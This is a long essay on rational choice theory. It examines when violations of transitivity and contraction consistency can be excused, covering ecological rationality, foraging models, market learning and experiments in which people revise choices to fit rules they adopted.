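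This limit restores some force to the rules, but, as Sen had said, they then depend on something outside themselves. To apply the limit, one must already know which differences are worth caring about, and transitivity and contraction consistency do not specify that. Broome accepted this and used it against followers of David Hume, who hold that no preference is irrational by itself and that preferences can be irrational only when several fail to fit together. He argued that this position is untenable, because if a person may prefer anything to anything, she may also prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen, and then her preferences will always fit together.

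Mamou thinks a Humean can avoid this problem. Decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything that matters to the person deciding, so it doesn't address whether she ought to care about those things. On this view, cowardice belongs in the description of Maurice's options because he minds being a coward, whether or not he is right to mind. In 1996, the philosopher James Dreier proposed testing whether such a concern is genuine by asking about choices that nobody could face. For example, if Maurice would prefer staying at home, having turned down only Rome, to going mountaineering, then he really does distinguish between two ways of staying at home.

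Mamou finds that test unreliable, but he and Dreier agree that a real concern is enough. Herb, as Filipović describes him, doesn't meet even that standard. He wants only a high return, so by his own account the rejected company shouldn't matter. A different Herb might sincerely mind which shares he had turned down, for no further reason. Broome would still call him irrational, while Mamou's approach seems not to. Sen's argument doesn't depend on who is right about this second Herb, because both have to consult something other than the choices. Broome has to consider what is worth caring about, and Mamou what the chooser does care about.

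Broome's limit is also hard to apply to intermediate cases. Filipović imagines a Maurice who isn't worried about cowardice. If he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Feeling silly is a good enough reason to count this as a different outcome if it makes the evening worse, but whether it should count against the evening is what was in question. If silliness counts, it is not obvious why Herb's hatred should not. The woman who expects to regret missing £18 presents a similar difficulty, which may be why philosophers disagree about her.

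Filipović would rather give up fine redescription altogether and accept that rules such as transitivity apply only in some domains. We could then accept Maurice's cycle and still condemn Herb's. But somebody would have to decide where the rules apply, and it's hard to see how they could do that without asking what people in each domain are trying to achieve.

### Building the norm into the theory

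Bossert and Suzumura thought economists could accept Sen's examples and keep most of their methods. They added a list of prohibitions to the usual theory. Each entry pairs a menu with an option that a norm forbids people to choose from it. For the guest, the list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when the only alternative is taking nothing.

They then call a person's choices rational, given the norm, if there is some preference relation under which, from each menu, she chooses exactly those permitted options that are at least as good as every other permitted option. When she leaves the last apple, she reveals no preference for going without, because the norm had already ruled the apple out. Her choice is therefore compatible with taking one of two apples, which does reveal that she likes an apple at least as much as nothing. Bossert and Suzumura prove that such a relation exists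 if and only if the choices meet a revised consistency condition: if her choices have shown a permitted option to be at least as good as every permitted option on a menu, it must be among those she chooses from that menu.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that the theory assumes people never break the norm. A guest who cares about politeness and would leave the last pear may still take the last mango if she loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. A list of prohibitions also doesn't suit the arbitrator, who weighs disappointments against each other and doesn't regard any division as forbidden.

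The theory also has the same weakness as unlimited redescription. Bossert and Suzumura require only that the norm leave something to choose on every menu. A norm that forbade everything except what the person in fact chose would meet this requirement, and any choices would then count as rational. Bossert and Suzumura say they do not endorse arbitrary norms. But to exclude such norms, someone has to judge which norms people really follow, and the revised condition can't settle that.

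### Counting the rankings

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, take a different approach that does not require knowing anyone's motives. They count how many rankings of the options are needed to explain all of a person's choices, if each choice must be the best available according to at least one ranking. One ranking is enough for someone who satisfies contraction consistency. Explaining the diner's choices takes two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Inconsistency is then a matter of degree, and an explanation that uses more rankings is less convincing.

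Explaining a customer's choices among N dishes never takes more than N − 1 rankings. One way to construct them is to pick a dish she does not order from the full menu as a reserve, then write a ranking for each other dish, with that dish first and the reserve second. When she orders one of the other dishes, that dish's ranking explains her choice. When she orders the reserve, some other dish must be missing from the menu, and the missing dish's ranking explains her choice. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as N grows, the share of all possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero. So if two or three rankings explain someone's choices from a long list of options, they capture something about the person that would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

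The man with the cake shows where this measure goes wrong. With four slices, labelled from A, the largest, to D, the smallest, two rankings account for everything he does:

- B, A, D, C
- C, D, A, B

From A, B and C he takes B, which is best on the first ranking. From A and C he takes C, which is best on the second. His choice from every other plate is also best on one of the two rankings, but neither ranking resembles anything he might be thinking. In general, explaining his choices among N slices takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, so a thousand slices require ten. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a line from left to right would need more than 9,400 rankings for 10,000 candidates, close to the maximum of 9,999, although Kalai and colleagues suggest that she may only be balancing two opposite aims.

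Both people follow rules that take only a few words to state, so the number of rankings is a poor guide to how orderly they are. Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude and agree with Sen that the theorist should correct a description that leaves out someone's motives. They add that this applies even if the choices violate no rule. A guest's choices might satisfy contraction consistency even though the theorist has misunderstood what she cares about.

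### Which shifts have an excuse

Reasons of the kind Sen describes can be tested. If the diner switches to steak because frog's legs on the menu suggest a good kitchen, their presence should not affect his choice once a friend who knows the chef has vouched for the restaurant. If the guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, she should eat it when she is alone. A person whose choice still changes with the menu when the proposed reason no longer applies must have another reason or no reason at all.

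People can follow the same rule for different reasons, and sometimes without a good one. Kalai and colleagues compare the man with the cake to the customers, mentioned by the economist Daniel McFadden, who order the second-cheapest wine on the list. The man may not want to look greedy, while the customers may suspect that the cheapest wine is undrinkable. Following a rule does not by itself justify a choice. Someone who always ordered the second dish printed on the menu would follow a rule just as regularly, and we could describe the dishes by position so that he never violated contraction consistency. But a dish's position on the page does not affect the meal.

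The excuse also answers only the charge of inconsistency. A restaurant owner who knows the wine customers' habit might put his worst bottle second on the list. The customers would then be wrong about the wine and drink something nasty, but their choices would still be coherent. Similarly, a guest may follow a silly or harmful norm of politeness, and anyone who wants to criticise her for it has to criticise the norm.

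Other shifts can't be justified this way. Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet to the long shot. An experimenter adds a third bet, which wins on the same dice rolls as the long shot but pays $15 instead of $16, and she now chooses the long shot. The third bet gives her no information, because she already knew every chance and payoff. It has no social meaning either, since nobody else gets the bets she leaves and nobody will think less of her for taking one. She can't appeal to regret at missing a better prize, because the third bet never pays more than the long shot. The long shot is clearly better than the third bet, but that is no reason to prefer it to the safe bet.

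Like Herb, she could still split the long shot into two outcomes, according to whether a slightly worse version is on offer, but each of them would have to explain why the difference matters. If she can't, Sen's argument does not help her. She might reply instead that she had no settled preference between the first two bets and that adding the third led her to choose the long shot. That may well be true, but it is Slovic's defence, and it concedes that an irrelevant option determined her choice between the other two.

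## Ecological rationality as the standard

Sen had to know what the dinner guest cared about before he could say whether her choices made sense. Arkes and colleagues add that an observer must also consider her surroundings. They judge a way of deciding by how well it serves a person's goals in a given environment, and call this standard ecological rationality.

The standard builds on the distinction between coherence and correspondence, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond discussed in 1996. Coherence is agreement among a person's judgments and choices, and rules such as transitivity and contraction consistency are tests of it. Correspondence is success in the world, which includes accurate beliefs, health and money, and, for an animal, survival and offspring.

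Coherent beliefs can be inaccurate, and accurate beliefs can be slightly incoherent. A person who gives a 1% probability that HIV causes AIDS and a 99% probability that it doesn't is coherent, because the figures add up to 100%. Arkes and colleagues note that the South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and failed to provide timely treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. A person who gives figures of 99.9% and 1% violates a rule of probability but would have supplied the drugs.

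Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa object to judging a decision by its outcome. Their objection is weaker against ecological rationality, which applies to rules for deciding, because a bad betting rule will lose money over a thousand bets even if it wins the first.

A harder problem is that the standard requires a goal. When people guess which of two cities is larger, they want to be right. But someone choosing between cleaner air and a better computer may be working out what she wants as she answers, in which case it is unclear what would count as success.

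### Fitting the rule to the environment

Researchers who follow this approach identify a person's goal, list the rules she could use to reach it, and describe the environment. They then work out in which environments each rule does better than the others.

One such rule is take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person goes through clues such as whether each city is a national capital or has an airport, starting with the most reliable. She stops at the first clue that favours one city and ignores the rest. Ignoring the rest is often harmless, although Keeney and Raiffa called rules of this kind "naively simple". If three clues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the last two together can never outweigh the first, so adding up all the clues gives the same answer. Arkes and colleagues cite Özgür Şimşek's 2013 study of 51 environments, in which this condition or one of two related ones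 held in at least 90% of comparisons.

A simple rule can even be more accurate than a complex one when people have to estimate the weights from limited data. In 2008, Wübben and von Wangenheim studied managers who assumed that customers would not buy again if they had bought nothing for nine months. This rule was more accurate than a complex statistical model that used more information.

Arkes and colleagues also argue that a good rule can produce inconsistent answers. Besides Sen's last apple, they describe a 1992 experiment by Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug about a firm where anyone who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Each of four cards represented a past employee, with weekend work recorded on one side and days off on the other. The visible sides read "worked", "did not work", "day off" and "no day off", and participants had to pick the cards that could reveal a violation.

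Only someone who worked and got no day off can violate the rule, so the correct cards are "worked" and "no day off". Of the participants told to think as an employee, 75% picked those two. Most of those told to think as the employer picked "did not work" and "day off", a pair that only 2% of the employee group chose. The employer group was looking for people who took a day off without earning it.

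Arkes and colleagues say that the employers violated logic to avoid being cheated. But the employers may have understood the rule as a bargain in which only people who work at the weekend get the day off. The cards they chose are the right ones for testing that half of the bargain, so the employers may not have violated logic.

### A forager's preference cycle

The employers' apparent error may come from how they read the question, but biologists have described a preference cycle that seems to keep an animal alive. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, model an animal whose energy reserves can range from 0 to 40. It spends one unit in each period and starves if its reserves reach 0. When it finds food, it gains two units on average. Arkes and colleagues give these figures for three feeding sites:

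| Site | Chance of food per period | Chance of death by predator per period |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

The animal lives in an environment with only two of these sites and can move between them as its reserves change. If it maximises its chance of survival, then at reserves between 15 and 38 it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

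The animal chooses C over B because C offers more food for the same danger. Its other two choices depend on where it can go if it finds too little food. Site A has no predators, but on average the animal finds only enough food there to replace the energy it uses, so a run of bad luck could bring it close to starvation. It would then have to rebuild its reserves at the other site.

To see how much the other site matters, suppose that food always brings exactly two units, so the animal's reserves go up or down by one each period. If it feeds at a site where the chance of food is p, and starts with reserves of n, its chance of starving before it fills up is roughly

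((1 − p)/p)ⁿ

At reserves of 14, the chance of starving is about 1 in 5 million at site C, but about 6% at site B. An animal with access to A and C can therefore stay at A until its reserves fall to about 14, then move to C and almost certainly survive. If it has access to A and B instead, waiting that long is too dangerous, so it has to go to B while its reserves are still high and accept the small risk from predators.

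At reserves of 20, then, it prefers B to A when B is its only refuge, and A to C when C is its only refuge. Above 38 it prefers A to both of the others, and below 15 it prefers C to both, so there is no cycle in either range. For the same reason, it violates contraction consistency. With reserves of 20 and all three sites open, it feeds at A because it can fall back on C, but if C closes, it moves to B.

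Arkes and colleagues conclude that an animal with transitive preferences at these reserve levels would be worse off, and they stress that transitivity takes no account of reserves. But reserves alone can't explain the cycle, because all three preferences hold at the same reserve level. Houston and colleagues attribute the cycle to the animal's expectations about the future, since it can switch to a site it isn't using if it has bad luck later.

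A defender of transitivity can reply that the animal's preferences don't form a cycle if each option includes what the animal can do next. The A it chooses over C comes with C to fall back on, while the A it turns down for B comes with only B to fall back on, which is a much worse prospect. Each prospect has its own chance of survival, and the animal always takes the available one with the highest chance.

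We can check this reply by keeping the future fixed. Suppose all three sites will be open for the rest of the winter, but a storm leaves only two within reach for a single period. The animal will have the same options afterwards whichever two remain. At any given level of reserves, its chance of survival if it chooses a particular site therefore doesn't depend on which other site is within reach, so always choosing the site with the higher chance can't produce a cycle.

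*The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about a later model of animal choice, makes a similar point. In that model, the food available now indicates what will be available soon, much as the diner could infer something about the kitchen from the frog's legs. An animal that responds to this information may appear to violate transitivity while maximising utility.

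Experimenters can also accidentally make animals appear inconsistent by testing them at different levels of hunger. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* describes experiments that reproduced previously reported violations. The violations disappeared when the researchers removed differences in the animals' energy state, and changing that state was enough to produce them.

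Redescribing the forager's options meets Broome and Gustafsson's conditions, because what the animal can do later affects whether it survives. Both sides can therefore agree on where it should feed, but they still disagree about how useful transitivity is as a standard. An observer has to work out the animal's goal and future options before applying the rule, and could then calculate the best choice directly. The rule still excludes cyclic preferences among complete prospects, since an animal with such preferences could not be maximising its chance of survival.

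### Small worlds

Gigerenzer has since argued that the axioms of rational choice can bind us at most in what Savage called small worlds, where a person knows every way things could turn out and every consequence of her actions. Savage chose between lotteries in a small world, because he knew what each of the 100 tickets would pay. In most decisions about careers, medicine or investments, people don't have such complete knowledge.

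Savage himself gave planning a picnic and playing chess as examples that lie outside small worlds. Nobody can list everything that might happen at a picnic or compare all of the roughly 10¹²⁰ sequences of chess moves. He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to suppose that anyone could foresee every possibility and settle on one policy for the rest of her life. Gigerenzer concludes that people in such situations need simple rules that work well enough, even if those rules violate the axioms.

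His argument works best against the sure-thing principle, which requires a person to ignore the circumstances in which two actions lead to the same result. She can't reliably do that if she doesn't know what the possible circumstances are. Transitivity doesn't require her to know them, because it concerns only how she ranks the options. The department head can still collect the $75 from Mr. S., even though Mr. S. can't foresee how his career would go in any of the three jobs.

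In a large world, however, an offer may be informative. Mr. S. might reasonably wonder why the department head is so eager to move him, and revise his preferences between the jobs in light of that evidence. But if he has learned nothing, his ignorance of the future does not excuse the cycle.

### More beliefs than anyone can check

Arkes and colleagues also argue that full consistency can be impossible for anyone to achieve. A person with n beliefs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check for contradictions. If she knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each, she has 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs. Checking them at one second per pair would take about 156 eight-hour days.

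That would still not be enough, because a set of beliefs can be inconsistent even if every pair is consistent. She might believe that either Ann or Bob took the last biscuit, that Ann didn't, and that Bob didn't. Any two of these could be true, but not all three. To be sure her beliefs are consistent, she has to consider them together, and the number of combinations doubles with every belief she adds. Computer scientists have shown that checking probabilities across a network of related beliefs is also intractable in general, meaning no efficient method is known.

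Some kinds of consistency are still achievable. A shopper who gives each of 1,000 products a score and always picks the higher one will satisfy transitivity without checking any pairs. The hard part is finding scores that reflect what she wants. And even if people can't make their beliefs fully consistent, they may still have reason to make them more consistent.

Conflicting goals are a less convincing obstacle. Arkes and colleagues describe Daniel Merenstein, a doctor in Virginia who explained the harms and benefits of a prostate cancer test to a patient. The patient declined the test and later died of the disease. His family sued, and the court found Merenstein's residency programme liable for $1 million. Merenstein then recommended the test to every male patient, which protected him from lawsuits but conflicted with his view of good medicine. His situation was unfair, but he could weigh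 his patients' interests against the risk of a lawsuit and still have transitive preferences.

### Noisy minds

People make errors as they work through a problem, even one small enough to solve exactly. In 2016, Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues showed participants streams of values for competing options and found that people gave less weight to whichever option was behind at that moment. They argued that deciding this way can protect people from the effects of such errors, even though it sometimes creates preference cycles.

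Suppose a woman rates three flats on three features and halves any rating that is lower than its rival's:

| Flat | Light | Location | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The ratings for each flat add up to 6. But when she compares A with B, A gets 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 and B gets 0.5 + 3 + 2 = 5.5. By the same method, C beats B and A beats C, so her preferences form a cycle.

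Suppose she compares a flat rated 6, 6 and 3 with one rated 4, 4 and 4. The true totals are 15 and 12, and if she misremembers the gap between them by 4 points, she may choose the worse flat. Halving the lower rating in each pair gives totals of 13.5 and 8, and the same error can't reverse a gap of 5.5. The method fails in some close comparisons. A flat rated 9, 5 and 5 would lose to one rated 6, 6 and 6, although its true total is one point higher. She loses little from these mistakes, so she may do better overall with this method if her memory is unreliable. Tsetsos and colleagues found that people with more noise in the later stages of a decision relied more heavily on it.

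Andrew Howes and colleagues argued in the same year that an apparently irrelevant option can help someone who can't calculate values exactly. The woman who switched to the long shot when a slightly worse version of it appeared knew every chance and payoff, but she may still have been unsure what the bets were worth. Seeing one option clearly beat another can be evidence that the better one is good.

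Suppose someone is choosing among three options, A, B and C, and every ranking of them is equally likely. If she learns that A is better than C, only three of the six possible rankings remain, and A is better than B in two of them. The chance that A is better than B has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, so it makes sense for her to favour A.

This inference fails for the bets because the experimenter made the third one by taking $1 off the long shot's prize. It was bound to be worse than the long shot, so she learns nothing about the safe bet by comparing them. A shop can exploit her in the same way by putting an overpriced product next to the one it wants to sell.

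A rule's success in one environment therefore doesn't justify using it where it fails. Arkes and colleagues accept this, since their standard depends on the match between rule and environment. They adopt the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between the domain in which an ability evolved and the one in which people now use it. An ability's origins may explain why the woman falls for the shop's trick, but we have to look at the shop to judge whether she chose well.

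### Trading coherence for accuracy

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that people with limited minds often have to choose between ways of thinking that are more coherent and ways that are more accurate or lead to better decisions. He illustrates this with someone who is buying an automatic car and cares about price first and safety second:

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
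|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

If a car buyer always takes the cheapest car, her preferences are transitive, but she would accept a far more dangerous car to save a dollar. Ignoring price differences below $1,000 and choosing the safer car is more sensible. She then picks A over B and B over C for safety, but C over A because C is $1,200 cheaper. She makes better decisions in general, even though her preferences form a cycle.

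A person could avoid both problems by valuing each star at, say, $500. Subtracting the value of the stars from each price leaves $17,000 for A, $17,350 for B and $17,300 for C, so she ranks A first, C second and B last. Thorstad's argument is about people for whom this takes too much effort, and he says only that the tradeoff is common. She may also find it hard to say what a star is worth if she has never had to compare safety with money.

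Thorstad finds the same tradeoff in judgments of fact. Take-the-best can rely too heavily on a single clue. Thorstad thinks a person would usually be more accurate if she waited until one city was two clues ahead, but she could then judge that A is larger than B, B than C, and C than A. At least one of those judgments must be false, but a transitive ranking could do worse, since it can be wrong about all three pairs.

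People can also become less coherent by learning more rules for making decisions. Someone who knows several rules can pick one that suits each situation, but two of them may lead to opposite choices in similar cases. Using a single rule for everything would remove this risk, but it would often be the wrong rule for the situation.

### Partial coherence

Thorstad's opponents include Glauber De Bona and the philosopher Julia Staffel, who argue that people can benefit from becoming more coherent even if they never become fully so. Suppose a man gives a 70% probability to rain tomorrow and a 50% probability to no rain. He should be willing to pay 70p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains and 50p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells him both, he pays £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather, losing 20p. If he lowers his probabilities to 65% and 45%, he loses only 10p.

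His beliefs also become more accurate. One way to measure inaccuracy is to take the gap between each probability and the truth, square it, and add up the results:

| Probability of rain / no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 65% / 45% | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Each step towards coherence makes him more accurate whatever the weather, provided he moves in the right direction. If he changed to 30% and 70%, his beliefs would be fully coherent, but his inaccuracy on a rainy day would rise to 0.98.

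These calculations compare one set of beliefs with another and leave out the effort of moving between them. Thorstad compares methods of forming beliefs, and a method that produces more coherent beliefs may use time or attention that the man needs to check the forecast, so both arguments can be right. Whether he should try to be more coherent depends on how easily he can find the correction and what else he could do with his time. The calculations also concern probabilities, not preferences, so it would take a separate argument to show that someone with a preference cycle gains by removing part of it.

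### When consistency serves a goal

Arkes and colleagues value consistency when it helps someone achieve another goal. They describe research on *A. burtoni*, a fish whose males fight over territory. A male that sees A beat B and B beat C can infer that A is probably stronger than C, and so avoid attacking a rival that would injure him. His beliefs about strength are then transitive, which helps him only if stronger males tend to win.

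In law, consistency can serve fairness. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003) gave rape case files to 27 legal professionals and 127 advanced law students. The DNA evidence appeared either as conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the test gives a match if the defendant is not the source, or as natural frequencies, such as how many people in every 100,000 would match without being the source. The information was equivalent, but it led to different verdicts:

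| | Conditional probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who estimated correctly | 13% | 68% |
| Students who estimated correctly | 1% | 44% |
| Professionals who voted guilty | 45% | 32% |
| Students who voted guilty | 55% | 33% |

If expert witnesses use different formats in different trials, two defendants with the same evidence against them may receive different verdicts. Using one format would treat them more equally, but if courts chose conditional probabilities, most judges and jurors would misunderstand the evidence in every case. Arkes and colleagues therefore want courts to consistently use one format that people understand.

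## Whether a true preference lies beneath the answers

To judge the woman with the two bets by how well her choices serve her goals, we have to know which bet she wants. If she has a stable preference, she misreported it in at least one of her answers, and practice or reflection might bring it out. If she has none, an economist has no preference to correct her answers by.

### Learning in auctions

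Charles Plott, who had tried and failed with Grether in 1979 to explain preference reversals away, later argued that people can outgrow such anomalies. He set out this view, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In Sugden's summary, in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), each person has coherent preferences, but biases can influence her choices when a task is unfamiliar. With enough practice and enough at stake, she arrives at considered choices that reflect what she wanted all along. If so, economists would need psychology only to explain why people sometimes depart from the rational model.

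Kahneman objected in a published comment that Plott was treating rational behaviour as if it needed no explanation. He compared the study of rationality to the study of vision. People overestimate distances in fog, which is evidence that they use blur to judge how far away things are. A psychologist who studied only such illusions, and took accurate vision for granted, would not understand either. By the same reasoning, if people's choices become more consistent with practice, the change still needs to be explained. They may have discovered a preference, formed one, or learned a habit.

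Reversals offer a way to test the hypothesis. If they are errors in reporting a preference, practice should make them rarer, and more practice should not produce new ones. In 1996 James Cox and Grether found that the usual reversal could disappear over repeated auctions in which people saw what the bets paid after each round. They took this as support for Plott.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that a little market experience eliminated the usual preference reversal. With continued experience, people began to show the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet.

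Braga and colleagues also looked at why people changed their bids. They found little sign that people moved towards earlier market prices, but strong evidence that people bid less after a bad outcome. The long shot in the standard example loses 25 times out of 36, so a woman who buys it will usually see it lose and may offer less next time. At first this corrects a price that was too high. If she keeps cutting, she will eventually price the long shot below the safe bet, even if she would still choose the long shot. She knew the odds from the start, so she has learned nothing about the bet from losing. She seems to be reacting to bad luck, and it is hard to call that discovering what she wants.

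Markets remove some anomalies. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2009), in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, found that this gap shrank in repeated markets, but preference reversals did not decline in the same experiment. In earlier research on the gap, experienced traders might have been more consistent to begin with. To address this, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people market experience as part of a field experiment and found that experience alone could eliminate an important anomaly. Perhaps some sellers ask too much out of a habit of bargaining, and learn in a market that this loses them sales. If so, they had a steady value in mind even when they asked for more, as Plott supposed.

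But markets can also change what people think a thing is worth. The participants in Amsterdam who rolled a die before pricing a bottle of wine then traded bottles in groups of two or eight and priced the wine again. Their prices differed from their group's average by €2.06 before trading and by €1.64 afterwards. Those in the larger groups also stuck less closely to their original prices. If they had only discovered their own taste for the wine, they would have had no reason to set prices closer to those of the strangers they traded with.

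The participants may have treated other people's bids as a clue to the wine's quality, which would be sensible. That explanation doesn't work for Ariely and colleagues' auctions, where each group settled on its own arbitrary price for a sound that everyone had already heard. An observer who saw only one group could easily have wrongly concluded that its members had discovered the sound's true value.

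### Revising on reflection

Savage changed one of his answers to Allais after thinking it over, and Kahneman and Tversky expected most people to do the same. Slovic and Tversky had already tested this in 1974 by giving 29 people a version of Allais's gambles. Participants who violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for it, those who respected it read an argument for Allais's view, and everyone chose again. Few people changed their answers, and violating the principle remained the most common pattern. But the sample was small and the gambles were imaginary.

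Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They began by asking 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles, and decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them. If a participant adopted transitivity, and then chose A over B and B over C, she would automatically receive A instead of C. Without the rule, she would choose between A and C herself. Because the experimenters might pay her according to any of these decisions, she had a reason to adopt only the rules she agreed with.

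To test whether people would agree to any rule an experimenter proposed, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that gives C rather than A to a person who prefers A to B and B to C. On average, about 85% of participants adopted each of the six real rules, and about 10% adopted each opposite.

Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, most of them taken from earlier experiments because they tended to produce violations. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, the researchers showed participants the choices that conflicted with a rule they had adopted and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

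| Rule | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the same choice each time | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Contraction consistency | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |

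Branch independence requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when a part they share is replaced by another shared part. Savage's first answers to Allais broke this rule. Dominance requires choosing a gamble whose chance of beating any given prize is at least as good as the other's.

People who resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices usually kept the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. The evidence is strongest for transitivity, contraction consistency and making the same choice each time. It is much weaker for independence, which expected utility theory also requires.

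An online version with 500 people further weakens the case for independence. It tested only independence and its opposite, and when people's choices conflicted with either rule, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time. The opposite of independence is absurd, so some people who revise their choices may be following whatever rule is on the screen. Participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into this correlation, but one would not expect it if careful thought led people to accept independence.

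The conflicts that people left unresolved are also hard to interpret. Nobody has a good reason to prefer a dominated gamble, and 90% of participants adopted the dominance rule, yet they left almost half of their violations unchanged. Some may not have understood the explanation, and others may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing without a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

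The choice of rules probably doesn't explain why these results differ from those of 1974. The six rules averaged include some, such as contraction consistency, that people seldom have a good reason to break when they choose between gambles. But participants also changed their choices to fit branch independence, the rule Savage had broken, in 55% of violations, and nobody kept their original choices and dropped the rule. The 55% is a rough estimate because there were only 22 violations.

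A likelier reason is that the researchers explained the rules differently. Slovic and Tversky's participants read arguments about the gambles they faced, which for some included an argument against the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already endorsed a rule in the abstract, and saw no argument for breaking it. People can easily agree to a rule shown as a pattern of coloured circles without foreseeing that following it will later mean giving up a sure prize.

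Money and sample size probably don't account for the difference either. Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people who played for real money. Sixty of them violated the sure-thing principle at first, and 32 of those switched to following it after reading the argument for it. But of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading the argument for that, so the total number of violators barely changed. If reflection brings out people's true preferences, some true preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Alternatively, the arguments may have given people new preferences.

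### Coherence that fades

Reflection may change a preference while someone is still choosing. In 2004 Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak asked people to rate features of a job, such as the length of the commute, before and during a choice between two job offers. The ratings shifted in favour of the job they were about to choose. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues tested how long the shift lasts.

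In their first experiment, 28 students in Los Angeles chose between two imaginary employers. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but little holiday and a salary $600 below the industry average of $40,000. Bonnie's Best paid $800 above the average and gave more holiday, but its employees worked in cubicles and commuted for 35 minutes. The students rated these features before they saw the offers, again just after choosing, and again a week later, when they learned that both jobs had moved out of state.

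The researchers combined each student's ratings into a score, from −5 to 5, for how strongly the ratings favoured the job the student chose. The score averaged 0.41 before the students saw the offers and 0.95 when they chose. A week later it averaged 0.10, not significantly different from the initial average. In a second experiment, 82 students chose between two pairs of jobs, and the shift had faded within about 15 minutes for three of the four jobs. It persisted among students who chose Bonnie's Best, and Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation for this.

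Earlier experiments had found that most of the shift happens before people decide, so it is not just an attempt to justify a choice afterwards. Simon and colleagues think it helps people make difficult choices by widening a small difference between the options until one is clearly ahead. They suggest this could explain why clothes that seemed attractive in the shop end up unworn in the wardrobe.

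These results give some support to both sides. The students seem to have had fairly stable opinions about offices and commutes, since their ratings mostly returned to where they began. They also leaned slightly towards the job they eventually chose, even before they knew it was on offer. But one job gained a clear advantage over the other only around the time of the decision. An economist who waits for a confident, coherent choice and treats it as the person's true preference may be recording a strong preference that will soon fade.

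The evidence is limited because the job at Splendor was hypothetical, and people may keep thinking about a real job long after they accept it. In the first experiment, students also gave less importance to the drawbacks of their chosen job when they decided, and this change had not clearly reversed a week later.

Practice can make preferences more stable. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had 84 students earn points by listening to unpleasant noises that varied in loudness and length. One group began by reading descriptions of the noises, and a second also heard them. A third chose between pairs in which one option was plainly worse, and a fourth faced real tradeoffs, such as a louder noise for more points. All four groups then compared new noises. Preferences stabilised fastest among the students who had faced tradeoffs.

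Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct preferences when they are new to something and develop stable ones with experience. A man buying his first pushchair may not know whether he wants a heavy or a light one, while a mother who has pushed a heavy one for two years is sure she wants a light one. Plott also expected preferences to settle with experience, so the fact that they settle does not show whether people had them beforehand. The students probably had no rate of exchange between loudness and points when they arrived at the laboratory.

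### The inner rational agent

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose. If someone picks apples over oranges, economists conclude that she prefers apples, and Nielsen told Caltech that it "sounds crazy" to reply that she actually likes oranges more. But this method doesn't work when a cafeteria customer takes whichever comes first, fruit or cake. The manager has to put one of them first, and cannot tell which order is better for the customer just by watching what she takes.

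Many behavioural economists answer that the manager should consider what she would choose if she made no errors. Critics call trying to work this out "preference purification". Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler rely on a similar idea in libertarian paternalism, their proposal to arrange choices so that people tend to pick what they would judge best for themselves but remain free to pick something else.

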